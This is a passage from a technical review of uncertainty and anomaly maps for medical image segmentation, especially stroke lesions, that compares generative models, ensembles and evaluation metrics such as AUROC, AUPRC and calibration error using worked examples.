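The likelihood at a position depends on what the scan contains there, unlike the spread of 3DPixelCNN's predictions. Pinaya and colleagues also trained eight transformers, each reading the grid in a different order, so that each computed a token's likelihood from a different context. On head CT images with artificial shapes pasted in, the best achievable Dice rose from 0.457 for the autoencoder alone to 0.675 with the transformer, 0.768 with the masked residual and 0.895 with all eight orders. On real lesions, the full method reached 0.759 for brain tumours but only 0.378 for multiple sclerosis, where lesions are much smaller.

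Tokens are coarser than voxels. The version that *One-Class SVM on siamese neural network latent space for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) used as a comparison reduced a slice of 192 × 192 pixels to a 24 × 24 grid, so each token covered about 8 × 8 pixels. That is too coarse to trace the rim of a lesion, so the outline has to come from the residual.

The likelihood can be low in healthy tissue that varies a lot from person to person. If the transformer splits its probability equally among 400 tokens at some position, each has a probability of 0.0025, and the method will mark whichever one occurs as abnormal. The method can also miss a lesion, because the autoencoder may assign it to a codebook entry that is common in healthy brains, and the transformer then gives that token an ordinary probability. Pinaya and colleagues recognised this risk for whole images and tried to reduce it by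 training the autoencoder on several kinds of scan.

The results also depend on the threshold. Pinaya and colleagues chose 0.005 by testing values on held-out data, while *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* set its brain threshold from 30 slices of normal scans. A set that small may not include much of the normal variation that causes false alarms.

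### Inferring the anomaly mask directly

A residual has no built-in scale for judging how large a difference must be before it counts. Roy, Dorent and Burgos (2026), in *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior*, made that scale part of the model. They treated anomaly detection as an inverse problem, which means recovering an unknown image from an imperfect measurement of it. The unknown image is the patient's brain as it would look without disease, and the measurement is the actual scan. Such problems can usually be solved because the rule for how the measurement arises is known, but nobody has a rule for how disease changes a scan.

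Roy and colleagues approximate the rule with a mask that has a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The scan must match the healthy image where $m_i$ is near 1, but can differ where it is near 0. A diffusion model trained on healthy scans supplies the prior, meaning the probability of each healthy image before anyone looks at the patient's scan. The method infers the healthy image and the mask together.

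Let $d_i$ be the difference between the scan and the current healthy image, and $r$ the variation that the model expects at that stage of the process. Apart from terms that hold the mask near its starting value and keep neighbouring pixels similar, the mask has to balance two costs:

$$\frac{m_i^2 d_i^2}{2r^2} - \log m_i$$

The first term penalises differences at pixels marked normal, and the second penalises marking pixels abnormal. Setting the derivative with respect to $m_i$ to zero gives $m_i = r / \lvert d_i \rvert$, or 1 if the difference is smaller than $r$. With $r$ = 0.1, a difference of 0.05 leaves the mask at 1, and a difference of 0.4 lowers it to 0.25. The actual method draws samples instead of solving for the minimum, but the formula shows that the mask measures deviation relative to expected variation.

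On slices with large tumours, Roy and colleagues' full method reached a best possible Dice of 72.3%. Without the mask, the model reconstructed the tumour along with everything else, and Dice fell to zero. Without the term that keeps neighbouring pixels similar, Dice was 46.6%. A competing method trained with synthetic anomalies scored higher on these tumours, at 78.7%, but much lower on PET scans with simulated Alzheimer's-like changes, at 40.1% against 65.7% for Roy and colleagues' method. They did not test stroke.

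*A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also uses more than the residual. Its network estimates a probability distribution over an anomaly's position, shape and intensity, and the map adds the average estimated shape to the residual. Because the map uses only averages, it leaves out the spread of that distribution, which would express uncertainty about the anomaly.

Both methods produce better-founded anomaly maps, but like the 2019 map, these maps use no information from the segmentation network whose mistakes a reader wants to find. Mahé and colleagues also treat anomaly and uncertainty as separate, and recommend that future systems report voxel-wise confidence alongside the anomaly map.

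### The spread of samples from a diffusion model

Repeated sampling from a diffusion model can show uncertainty, because each run starts from different random noise and produces a slightly different image. In *Brain Latent Progression*, Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì (2025) used repeated sampling to predict how a person's brain MRI will look years later. They trained and tested the model on 11,730 scans from 2,805 people in three long-running studies of Alzheimer's disease.

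The model compresses the patient's earlier scan and generates a compressed future scan, guided by age, sex, cognitive status and the expected volumes of several brain regions. Puglisi and colleagues repeat this 64 times. They average the compressed results and decode the average to obtain the predicted scan, $\hat{y}$. They also decode each of the 64 results separately, as $\hat{y}^{(k)}$, and compute the uncertainty map at each voxel as

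$$U_i = \frac{1}{63}\sum_{k=1}^{64}\left(\hat{y}_i^{(k)} - \hat{y}_i\right)^2$$

The uncertainty value is higher at voxels where changing the starting noise changes the prediction, which means that the earlier scan and the other inputs are compatible with several outcomes there. In an example patient, the value increased around the fluid-filled ventricles for predictions further into the future.

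Puglisi and colleagues then compared the map with the squared difference between the predicted scan and the real follow-up. They left out the background, which would have inflated the result, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that ranking the voxels by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error. A correlation of 0.63 is fairly strong for predicted images and higher than that of most generative maps.

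The map still omits part of the error. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the plain average of the samples and $y_i$ is the true value, then

$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{k}\left(\hat{y}_i^{(k)} - y_i\right)^2 = \text{variance of the samples} + \left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2$$

The map shows only the variance of the samples. Suppose the samples at a voxel lie close to 0.70, with a variance of 0.0001, and the follow-up shows 0.30. The squared error is 0.16, which is 1,600 times the variance. This could well happen in patients with Alzheimer's disease, whose decline the model seems to underestimate. When it predicted from a single earlier scan, its average error in hippocampal volume was 0.031% of brain volume for these patients and 0.017% for cognitively normal people. If all 64 samples underestimate the shrinkage by a similar amount, the variance stays low. Conversely, the samples may vary widely at the edge of a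 ventricle even though their average is right.

The correlation of 0.63 was measured for image prediction and does not apply to lesion masks. Both the map and the error in this study concern the brightness of a future scan, whereas an error in a stroke mask is a wrong label from another network. Every voxel of a predicted scan also has some brightness error, but only about 0.4% of brain voxels had a wrong label in the stroke example. A map could rank the other 99.6% sensibly and still fail to flag the mislabeled ones.

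*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) should be interpreted with the same caution. It reconstructs images from scans that collected a quarter of the usual data, and in an abnormal brain its uncertainty map lined up with the diseased regions. Of the two kinds of map the study compared, only one visibly matched the pattern of reconstruction errors on knee scans. Even within image reconstruction, then, whether a map matches the errors can depend on the formula used to compute it.

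### Masks sampled from generative segmentation models

Some generative models produce lesion masks instead of scans. Training them requires expert masks, but their uncertainty does concern the label. Christensen and colleagues tested three kinds:

- A probabilistic U-Net draws a short random code and adds it to an ordinary segmentation network. Each code produces a different complete mask.
- A stochastic segmentation network predicts an average score for each pixel and how the scores vary together. A sampled mask can therefore shift a whole stretch of boundary at once instead of flipping isolated pixels.
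- A diffusion model starts from noise and gradually turns it into a mask, guided by the scan.

Christensen and colleagues make a map by averaging the masks sampled from each network and then applying the entropy formulas across networks. Suppose the samples average 0.6 at a voxel for one network and 0.2 for another. The overall mean is 0.4, so the predictive entropy is 0.971 bits. The entropies of the two networks are 0.971 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.846. The mutual information is the difference, 0.125 bits.

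The entropy rises when the sampled masks disagree, and a model trained on several experts' masks should learn to reproduce their disagreement. In the lung CT data that Christensen and colleagues used, four radiologists often disagreed about whether a nodule was there at all. If three of the four marked a voxel, an ideal model would give it a nodule probability of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.811 bits, even though its label, "nodule", matches the majority.

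The entropy stays low when every sampled mask leaves out the same lesion. This is a particular worry in stroke, where most scans have only one tracing. A model can then learn about disagreement only from similar lesions traced differently in different patients.

### Generative segmentation models against ordinary ensembles

Christensen and colleagues paired each of these three models, and an ordinary segmentation network, with five options for handling epistemic uncertainty, including dropout, ensembles and no method. This left 19 possible combinations, because an ordinary network with no such method gives only one answer. They trained each combination with five random seeds on each of the lung, throat and retina datasets, none of which covers stroke.

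Each combination was scored on three tasks: separating ordinary images from degraded ones or those taken with other cameras, matching the pixel-by-pixel disagreement among experts, and being well calibrated after a standard conversion of uncertainty into confidence. The table gives average ranks over the tasks, where 1 is best and 19 worst.

| Model | Lung CT | Throat MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
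| Ordinary network, ensemble of five | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary network, dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, single | 15.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, ensemble of five | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Probabilistic U-Net, single | 15.2 | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| Probabilistic U-Net, ensemble of five | 8.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Diffusion, single | 12.3 | 15.3 | 17.7 |
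| Diffusion, ensemble of five | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The ensemble of ordinary networks came first on two datasets and second on the third, even though it was the simplest design in the comparison. Ensembling also improved every generative model, often substantially. Sampling many masks from one trained network is evidently a poor substitute for training several networks, perhaps because all the samples share the errors that network has learned.

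The study also tested whether the epistemic and aleatoric parts do the jobs that theory gives them. Epistemic uncertainty should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty at matching expert disagreement, and their total at calibration. For scores where higher is better, Christensen and colleagues compare the score $U_c$ of the theoretically correct measure with the score $U_i$ of the alternative:

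$$\Delta = \frac{\arctan(U_c / U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}$$

Equal scores give 0, and scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.18. A negative value means the wrong measure did better, a sign that the two parts are entangled. The correct measure did better for most models and tasks, and ensembles separated the parts best, but entanglement was still common. Outside the ensembles, detection of unfamiliar images depended on the aleatoric method as well as on how the model handled epistemic uncertainty, when it should depend only on the latter. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant, to make up for its small size, did not help.

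These results favour ensembles but have limited relevance to stroke. The images were 2D and cropped around the region of interest, so a network had little chance to miss a second lesion elsewhere in the organ. Only the calibration task assessed whether individual pixels were right, and the best method for that task varied between datasets. All the generative models in the comparison produced masks, so it did not test residuals, token likelihoods or other maps from models of healthy scans.

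### The case for each kind of map

The best argument for a generative model of scans is that it can learn without lesion masks and can respond to diseases that nobody labeled. It could also help at voxel D in the first section's table, where all five networks gave a lesion probability of 0.02. No uncertainty formula can flag the error from five identical, confident outputs. A model of healthy brains has not learned from the same lesion masks, so it could still flag the missed infarct if the tissue looks abnormal.

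This may not work often in stroke. Mahé and colleagues found Dice scores of only 0.148 to 0.331 for stroke, compared with 0.301 to 0.770 for brain tumours, when researchers set the threshold on separate validation data. Most of the stroke studies used T1-weighted scans of old strokes, in which dead tissue can resemble normal fluid. Fresh infarcts on DWI are brighter and should be easier to find. None of the 33 studies reported how many separate lesions its map found, so the low scores might reflect poor outlines more than missed lesions. Detection can also degrade badly when as few as 3% of the supposedly healthy training scans show disease. Many of the lesion-free scans in the 2019 stroke study showed older vascular damage, which its generator may have learned to treat as normal.

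An ensemble needs labelled scans and several training runs, but it measures uncertainty about the segmentation itself. The same networks produce the mask and the uncertainty map, so the map changes when their mistakes change. An ensemble looks like the better first choice for a hospital that already has a few hundred traced scans.

A generative map is worth adding if it catches errors on which the ensemble's members agree, and that depends on why they agree. If they all miss an infarct because it is barely brighter than normal tissue, a model of healthy brains will probably reproduce it and so miss it too. But if their labelled scans contained no brainstem infarcts, for example, and they miss one for that reason, a model trained on thousands of healthy brainstems may still flag the tissue as clearly abnormal.

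## Comparing the map with actual errors, voxel by voxel

Ensemble maps and generative maps can both be tested directly by checking whether their values are higher at the voxels that the segmentation network got wrong. The result depends heavily on which voxels are included and which summary score is used.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the segmentation network, including its preprocessing, its probability cut-off and any clean-up of the mask. The errors must come from the mask that a reader would see.
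2. Run the network on the held-out patients and build an error map, which is 1 where the label differs from the reference mask and 0 elsewhere.
3. Fix the region to score before looking at any results.
4. Compute the error AUROC and the error AUPRC, and compare the AUPRC with the prevalence of errors, meaning the share of scored voxels that are wrong.
5. Check whether the network's probabilities are calibrated.
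6. Average the uncertainty separately over true positives (lesion voxels that the network found), true negatives (healthy voxels that it left unmarked), false positives and false negatives.
7. Put an interval around every score by resampling patients.

The last step resamples patients rather than voxels because voxels from one patient share a scanner, a lesion and often a single cause of error. With 50 test patients, researchers draw 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the scores, repeat the process a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Resampling voxels would make this range far too narrow. For example, if each patient contributes 3,400 voxels and 29% of all voxels are wrong, treating the 170,000 voxels as independent gives a standard error of about 0.001 for the share of wrong voxels.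 If that share varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correct standard error is about 0.02.

Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, resample whole images in this way. Researchers can also either pool all voxels or score each patient separately. Pooling gives a patient with a 100-millilitre infarct a hundred times the weight of one with a 1-millilitre infarct. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* avoids this unequal weighting by computing an AUROC for each case.

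### A high AUROC with few useful flags

Suppose a scan has a million voxels, of which 1,000 are wrong. At some threshold, the uncertainty map flags 90% of the wrong voxels and only 5% of the correct ones. Such a map would separate the two groups very well. If the uncertainty values in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.98.

The threshold flags 900 wrong voxels and 49,950 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flags that fall on errors, is therefore 900 / 50,850, or under 2%. Precision is this low because correct voxels outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1. AUROC doesn't reflect that imbalance because it depends only on the rates of flagging within each group.

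AUPRC does reflect how rare errors are. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall (the share of wrong voxels caught) as the threshold falls. A map of random numbers has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence of errors, here 0.001, so even 0.05 would be 50 times the chance level. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) warns that AUROC may look optimistic when errors are rare, and adds average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, to be compared with the error rate.

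Uncertainty values too low for anyone to notice can also raise a map's AUROC. Voxel D in the first section's table lies in the missed infarct and has a predictive entropy of only 0.141 bits, but most healthy brain tissue has even lower entropy. If 95% of correctly labelled voxels have lower entropy than D, then D outranks them and raises the AUROC. A threshold low enough to flag D would also flag the other 5%, nearly 13,000 correctly labelled voxels in this patient's brain.

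### The choice of region

Restricting the score to voxels near the lesion removes the easy background and can completely change how well a map appears to perform. Suppose a crude map of the same stroke patient has only two values, high on the whole predicted mask and on the 300 missed voxels at the rim of the main lesion, and low everywhere else, including the small infarct. It flags 3,100 voxels, of which 700 are segmentation errors, so its precision is 23% and its recall is 70%.

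| Region scored | Voxels | Prevalence of errors | AUROC | Precision / prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 260,000 | 0.4% | 0.85 | 59 |
| Both masks plus a margin of 6,600 voxels | 10,000 | 10% | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| Both masks only | 3,400 | 29% | 0.35 | 0.8 |

All three rows use the same map and the same flags. Over the whole brain, the map appears to perform well because uncertainty is low across 256,600 healthy voxels. Inside the two masks, it performs worse than chance because every correct voxel there is a true positive, and uncertainty is high at all of them but low at 30% of the errors.

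Published studies evaluate uncertainty maps over very different regions. The PET/CT study scores only voxels in the predicted or reference mask. In *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026) compute calibration over all voxels within 15 mm of either mask's boundary. AUROC or calibration values from one region can't be compared with those from another, even on the same scans.

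It seems best to report results for both the whole brain and the two masks, since neither is enough alone. A radiologist has to search the whole brain, but scoring over all of it makes the map look better than it is. Scoring within the two masks is a much harder test, but they contain no correctly labelled healthy tissue, so the result doesn't measure false alarms elsewhere in the brain. Any region drawn from the reference mask is also available only during testing, because in practice nobody has marked the missed infarct.

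### Calibration is a separate question

AUROC depends on the order of the uncertainty values, whereas calibration depends on the size of the probabilities. To measure it, researchers sort the scored voxels into bins by predicted lesion probability. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ voxels, with average predicted probability $\bar{p}_b$ and a fraction $f_b$ that is truly lesion, the expected calibration error is

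$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \lvert \bar{p}_b - f_b \rvert$$

A bin with an average prediction of 0.8 in which 60% of voxels are lesion has a gap of 0.2.

Brioso and colleagues show how separate the two properties are. They segmented lymph nodes and the spleen on CT scans from 45 patients and used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For a single network, this halved the ECE from 0.062 to 0.031 and left Dice at 0.838. In a single two-class network, dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change which voxels lie closest to the 0.5 cut-off, so the entropy ranking and the error AUROC stay the same.

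ECE describes the network's probabilities, so it does not directly apply to maps of $\sigma$ or reconstruction residuals, which are not probabilities. For those maps, researchers can bin the values and plot the share of wrong voxels in each bin, which should at least rise as the values increase.

### AsymFeX on three stroke datasets

Among these studies, *AsymFeX* gives the fullest published comparison for stroke. Its network compares each part of the brain with its mirror image on the other side. The network runs 30 dropout passes per case, with a dropout rate of 10% in the last two encoder layers, and the scored region is both masks plus a narrow margin.

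The test patients come from three datasets. AISD provides 52 plain CT scans taken within a day of the first symptoms, and ATLAS provides 300 T1-weighted MRI scans of older strokes. ISLES'24 provides CT perfusion scans from 40 patients, on which the network marks both the infarct and the penumbra, the surrounding tissue that treatment may still save. The network is not tested on DWI.

| Data | AUROC | AUPRC | Prevalence | AUPRC / prevalence | ECE |
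|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISD | 0.810 | 0.368 | 0.130 | 2.8 | 0.081 |
| ATLAS | 0.728 | 0.383 | 0.195 | 2.0 | 0.144 |
| ISLES'24, infarct | 0.771 | 0.482 | 0.252 | 1.9 | 0.169 |
| ISLES'24, penumbra | 0.705 | 0.436 | 0.284 | 1.5 | 0.166 |

The uncertainty maps carry information about errors, with AUROC between 0.71 and 0.81 and AUPRC above prevalence in every case. AISD has the lowest AUPRC but the highest relative to prevalence, because errors are rarest there. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, and an interval based on 40 patients could be wide.

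The margin probably makes the test much easier, because most of the voxels it adds are healthy ones that the network labels correctly and with little uncertainty. If Dice is $D$, wrong voxels are a fraction $(2-2D)/(2-D)$ of the union of the two masks. The average Dice on AISD is 0.68, which gives 48%, but the reported prevalence of errors is 13%. An average over patients does not convert exactly into a pooled count, but the margin very likely accounts for more than half of the scored voxels.

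The averages by type of voxel say more about what the map could do for a reader:

| Data | True positive | False positive | False negative | True negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISD | 0.172 | 0.500 | 0.288 | 0.074 |
| ATLAS | 0.221 | 0.478 | 0.243 | 0.090 |
| ISLES'24, infarct | 0.303 | 0.657 | 0.483 | 0.248 |
| ISLES'24, penumbra | 0.455 | 0.662 | 0.550 | 0.307 |

False positives stand out on the uncertainty maps in every dataset, but missed lesion voxels do not. The missed voxels stand out least on ATLAS, where their uncertainty averaged 0.243, compared with 0.221 for correctly detected lesion voxels. Uncertainty is therefore a weak warning of missed stroke. If the values in the two groups are spread similarly, a threshold that flags half of the missed voxels will also flag nearly half of the correctly detected ones.

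The map is a little more useful than those two numbers suggest, because the reader can also see the mask. Missed voxels lie outside it, so the reader only has to distinguish them from healthy tissue, and correctly labelled healthy voxels near the lesion had an average uncertainty of only 0.090. On ATLAS, a lower threshold outside the mask than inside it might therefore catch a useful share of the missed tissue. Brioso and colleagues also compare errors with correct voxels separately inside and outside the mask. Their first score is the share of false positives flagged minus the share of true positives flagged, and their second is the share of false negatives flagged minus the share of true negatives flagged.

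The published averages do not show which missed tissue the map would flag. Suppose that uncertainty averaged 0.45 in missed voxels at the rims of detected lesions and 0.02 in those in entirely overlooked lesions. With an overall average of 0.243, almost half of the missed voxels would be in lesions where the map showed almost no uncertainty. The published averages would also fit moderate uncertainty on every missed lesion. *AsymFeX* does not distinguish between these two cases. The difference is crucial for a patient with a second infarct, because in the first case the map would give almost no warning if that infarct were overlooked.

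### An AUROC of 0.97 and a calibration error of 0.915

Wong and colleagues report much higher AUROC values for brain tumours. On 126 test patients, entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.977 for the ready-made network and 0.975 for the one trained with dropout. These values seem to be calculated over the whole cropped scan, in which 98.5% of voxels had a predicted probability below 0.05. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may inflate the values.

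On the enhancing tumour, the ready-made network had a Dice of 0.918 and an ECE of 0.170, while the dropout-trained network had a Dice of 0.714 and an ECE of 0.915. An ECE of 0.915 is extremely high, since a network that gave every voxel a probability of 0.5 could not have an ECE above 0.5. Wong and colleagues conclude that the dropout-trained network's probabilities carry no information about where the enhancing tumour is.

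Part of the figure comes from the choice of region. They scored every voxel with a predicted probability above 0.1, plus every voxel that was truly tumour. Every scored voxel below 0.1 is therefore tumour, so the observed tumour frequency in those bins is always 1. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 10,000 voxels a probability of 0.05, and 500 of them are tumour. The rule discards the 9,500 healthy voxels, so the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency rises from 0 to 0.95.

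Wong and colleagues repeated the calculation with cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.30 and obtained values from 0.888 to 0.948. They take this as evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the cut-off. But every version includes voxels below the cut-off only if they are tumour, so changing the cut-off can't show how much this rule affects the result. The rule doesn't fully explain the high values, since the other network reached only 0.170 in the same calculation.

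The larger difficulty is that 0.915 does not fit the reported Dice. With a mask cut-off of 0.5, a correctly labelled voxel has a probability within 0.5 of its true value (0 or 1), and a wrongly labelled one can be off by at most 1. Averaging within bins can only shrink these differences. If a share $w$ of the scored voxels is wrong, then

$$\text{ECE} \le w + 0.5(1-w)$$

An ECE of 0.915 therefore requires $w$ to be at least 0.83. The scored region contains every true positive, false positive and false negative, so at most 17% of its voxels can be true positives, and Dice over the pooled voxels can be at most

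$$\frac{2 \times 0.17}{2 \times 0.17 + 0.83} = 0.29$$

The reported average Dice is 0.714. The pooled value need not match it, because pooling gives more weight to patients with large tumours. But the standard deviation across patients was only 0.117, so pooling would explain the gap only if a few very badly segmented patients had a large part of all the enhancing tumour in the dataset. It seems more likely that the two calculations differ in some other way, such as in their cut-offs or in the network output channels they use.

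The reliability curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability, supports the same conclusion. Wong and colleagues describe it as flat at about 0.40 for predictions between 0.1 and 0.9. The gap between observed frequency and prediction can't exceed 0.5 in that range, so if the total is 0.915, at most 17% of the scored voxels can have predictions there. The rest must have predictions below 0.1, where the frequency is fixed at 1, or above 0.9.

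The figure of 0.915 is not a reliable estimate of how far the network's probabilities are from the truth. The flat part of the curve is more reliable, because the calculation includes voxels with a predicted probability above 0.1 whether or not they are tumour. About 40% of these voxels were tumour whether the network predicted 0.2 or 0.8, which is poor calibration. The very low entropy on the enhancing tumour, which did not rise in badly segmented patients, does not depend on the ECE calculation, although a mix-up of channels could have affected it too. The broader warning also still applies, because two networks had almost the same AUROC even though one segmented the enhancing tumour much worse and with less uncertainty.

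### Errors gather at the boundary

Most wrong voxels lie along the edge of a lesion, and so does most of the uncertainty. *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows both patterns in brain tumours. It also shows some cases in which the network missed parts of the enhancing tumour or confused them with the tumour core. Picking out the wrong voxels within the edge is harder than finding the edge. When Maganti and Gowda tested uncertainty maps on images of retinal vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps, AUROC was consistently lower in a narrow band around the boundary than over the whole image.

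An uncertainty map can also fail to flag a missed lesion and still have a high overall AUROC if most of the errors are at lesion boundaries. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for separate groups of errors, weighted by their number of voxels, provided that each group is compared with the same correct voxels. If 950 wrong voxels at the edge of a large lesion have an AUROC of 0.95, and 50 wrong voxels in a missed infarct have an AUROC of 0.5 (chance level), the overall AUROC is still about 0.93.

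A simple remedy is to score the groups separately. Roca and colleagues define a distant false negative as a lesion voxel more than 5 mm from any voxel that the network marked, and define a distant false positive correspondingly. They used this rule to map typical errors, but it could also give one AUROC for errors at the edge and another for errors elsewhere. The next section takes this further by counting whole lesions.

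Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, propose three scores that take position into account. Boundary uncertainty concentration (BUC) compares the average uncertainty near the predicted boundary, $\mu_{\text{near}}$, with the average elsewhere, $\mu_{\text{far}}$:

$$\text{BUC} = \frac{\mu_{\text{near}}}{\mu_{\text{near}} + \mu_{\text{far}}}$$

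The formula has no term for actual segmentation errors, so a map that only traced the outline of the predicted mask would score a perfect 1, even though it would miss the stroke patient's second infarct.

Boundary-aware ECE groups voxels by distance from the reference boundary and compares each group's average uncertainty with its share of wrong voxels, giving more weight to groups near the boundary. A missed infarct has its own reference boundary, so its voxels count, but they are grouped with voxels at the rim of the main lesion. Too much uncertainty at the rim can therefore cancel out too little in the missed infarct.

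The third score, SPACE, avoids most of that cancellation. It blurs the uncertainty map $U$ and the error map $E$ with the same Gaussian filter $G$ and averages the absolute difference:

$$\text{SPACE} = \text{mean}\,\lvert G * U - G * E \rvert$$

High uncertainty at one lesion can't make up for low uncertainty at another if they are far enough apart. But the average over the whole brain gives little weight to a small lesion. If the map is zero throughout the 300-voxel infarct, the score rises by at most 300 / 260,000, or about 0.001.

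Boundary-aware ECE and SPACE also require an uncertainty value that can be read as an error probability. If a model is well calibrated, the voxels it gives a lesion probability of 0.6 are mislabelled 40% of the time, but their entropy is 0.971 bits. Researchers would have to convert entropy into an error probability before using either score.

Zeevi and colleagues tested the scores on prostate MRI, with two dropout maps per case. One used a high fixed dropout rate that spread uncertainty widely, and the other used adaptive rates that emphasised the boundary. The second map scored better on SPACE in 96% of comparisons, on BUC in 92% and on boundary-aware ECE in 90%, compared with 83% for ordinary ECE and 73% for AUROC. (The paper reports 36 cases, but its percentages are consistent with 48 comparisons.) The test is partly circular, because the team decided in advance that the boundary map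 was better. It provides useful evidence that the new scores can detect diffuse noise, but it doesn't show that they can identify a map that flags missed lesions.

### What a picture can establish

Many papers support their uncertainty maps mainly with pictures. A good example from acute stroke is *Boundary-aware and uncertainty-guided deep learning for multimodal magnetic resonance imaging segmentation*, by Xing, Luo and colleagues (2026). They trained five versions of a network on DWI and two other kinds of MRI, averaged their outputs and computed the entropy. For one representative patient, they show the scan, the reference mask, the prediction, the entropy map and the error map side by side. Entropy is high mainly around the lesion's edge, where most of the visible errors also lie. A second example is in the supplement.

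Such a picture can show that the map is not random noise and that it lined up with errors at least once. A single missed infarct on a dark part of the map would also disprove the claim that the map always flags missed lesions. The picture can't show how often the map succeeds. The researchers choose the patient, the slice and the colour scale, and a plain band drawn around the predicted mask might look just as convincing.

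Xing and colleagues also report numbers for the 50 test patients, and these are more informative. In the candidate lesion region, ECE was 0.134 and 25.6% of voxels were wrong. Among the 80% of voxels with the least uncertainty, 21.1% were wrong, and among the least uncertain half, 15.2%. Simple subtraction gives the error rates among the voxels removed:

| Voxels flagged | Share of flagged voxels that are wrong | Share of all errors caught |
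|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain 20% | 43% | 34% |
| Most uncertain 50% | 36% | 70% |

Flagging the same number of voxels at random would catch 20% and 50% of the errors. The map helps, but less than it appears to in the picture, and 30% of the errors lie in the half of the region with the lowest uncertainty.

Xing and colleagues also use uncertainty-weighted accuracy, which measures how often the network is right among the 20% most uncertain voxels, and they treat higher values as better. That makes sense for testing the network in difficult places, but a map that is better at flagging errors would score lower, because more of the errors would fall among its most uncertain voxels.

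They also observe that small isolated lesions away from the main one were a common source of error and often coincided with higher uncertainty. This is the paper's most encouraging observation for a patient with a second infarct, but they don't report how many of these lesions the map failed to flag.

### When the reference mask is wrong

All of these scores assume that the reference mask is right. In stroke imaging, this is roughly true for large lesions but less so for small ones. *Tissue Is the Issue*, a review of methods for measuring infarct volume, cites a study in which measurement error between raters rose to 20% for infarcts under 5 millilitres. The missed infarct in the running example is in that range, at 1.5 millilitres.

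An expert can also overlook a lesion. *USE-Evaluator* (2022) describes a stroke scan for which one expert left the mask empty although an ambiguous lesion was visible. Any voxel a network marks in that scan counts as a false positive, even if the network is right. In *DeepISLES*, de la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues (2025) combined three leading algorithms from a stroke segmentation competition and found that neuroradiologists preferred the resulting masks to hand-drawn ones. This doesn't prove that the combined masks were more accurate, but it suggests that some of the network's supposed errors are errors in the reference.

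Mistakes in the reference limit the score that even an ideal map can reach. Suppose 200 of 1,000 apparent errors are mistakes in the reference, and the map treats those voxels like any others the network labelled correctly. If it ranks the 800 real errors perfectly, its AUROC is about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If the expert and the network both miss a lesion, a map that flags it also scores lower, because each flagged voxel counts as a false alarm. This could penalise generative maps in particular, since catching such lesions is the main reason to use them.

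Often neither expert is clearly wrong. Maganti and Gowda found that two observers disagreed on only 5.3% of pixels in one set of retinal images, and that 91.7% of the disagreement was within two pixels of a boundary. On the disputed pixels, every map they tested had an AUROC near chance. This is expected, because a map can show that a pixel is doubtful but not which observer will supply the reference. When they scored only the pixels on which the observers agreed, most of the weakness near boundaries remained, so disagreement explains only part of it.

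A map that reproduces expert disagreement may still be useful, but expert disagreement is a different target from the network's errors. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) found that pixel-wise uncertainty was related to both, and that a simple U-Net was competitive with more elaborate models for finding errors. However, in Maganti and Gowda's sensitivity analysis on the retinal images, changing the target reversed the ranking of methods in 57% of the settings tested.

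Conventional training also tends to understate disagreement between experts. In *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (2022), conventionally trained networks produced less entropy than the experts' masks for multiple sclerosis lesions and spinal cord grey matter. Networks trained on soft labels, which keep intermediate values where experts differ, came closer to the experts' variation, although one version slightly overstated it.

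A stroke study with two independent tracings could report the error AUROC separately for voxels where the experts agree and voxels where they differ. If there is only one tracing, a second radiologist could at least re-examine the distant errors with low uncertainty, without seeing the map or the network's mask, because a silent failure in those voxels looks the same as a mistake in the reference.

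## Turning voxel values into a warning about a lesion or a patient

A radiologist with a list of stroke scans to read cannot study 260,000 uncertainty values for each one. It would be more useful to flag the patients whose masks need checking and show where to check. Both require a rule for combining voxel values into one score for each patient or region, and that score can be unreliable even when the map ranks voxels well.

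Early work on stroke combined slices instead of voxels. Herzog, Murina and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating uncertainty in deep neural networks for MRI based stroke analysis*, trained a Bayesian network to decide whether each 2D MRI slice showed a stroke, then merged the slice results into one diagnosis per patient. The best merging rule gave the correct diagnosis for 95.9% of 511 patients, and the wrong diagnoses tended to have higher uncertainty. But a patient's diagnosis is still correct if the network detects one obvious infarct and misses a second. The later studies in this section mostly score lesion masks, which can be wrong in many more ways.

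### Six scores for one patient

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
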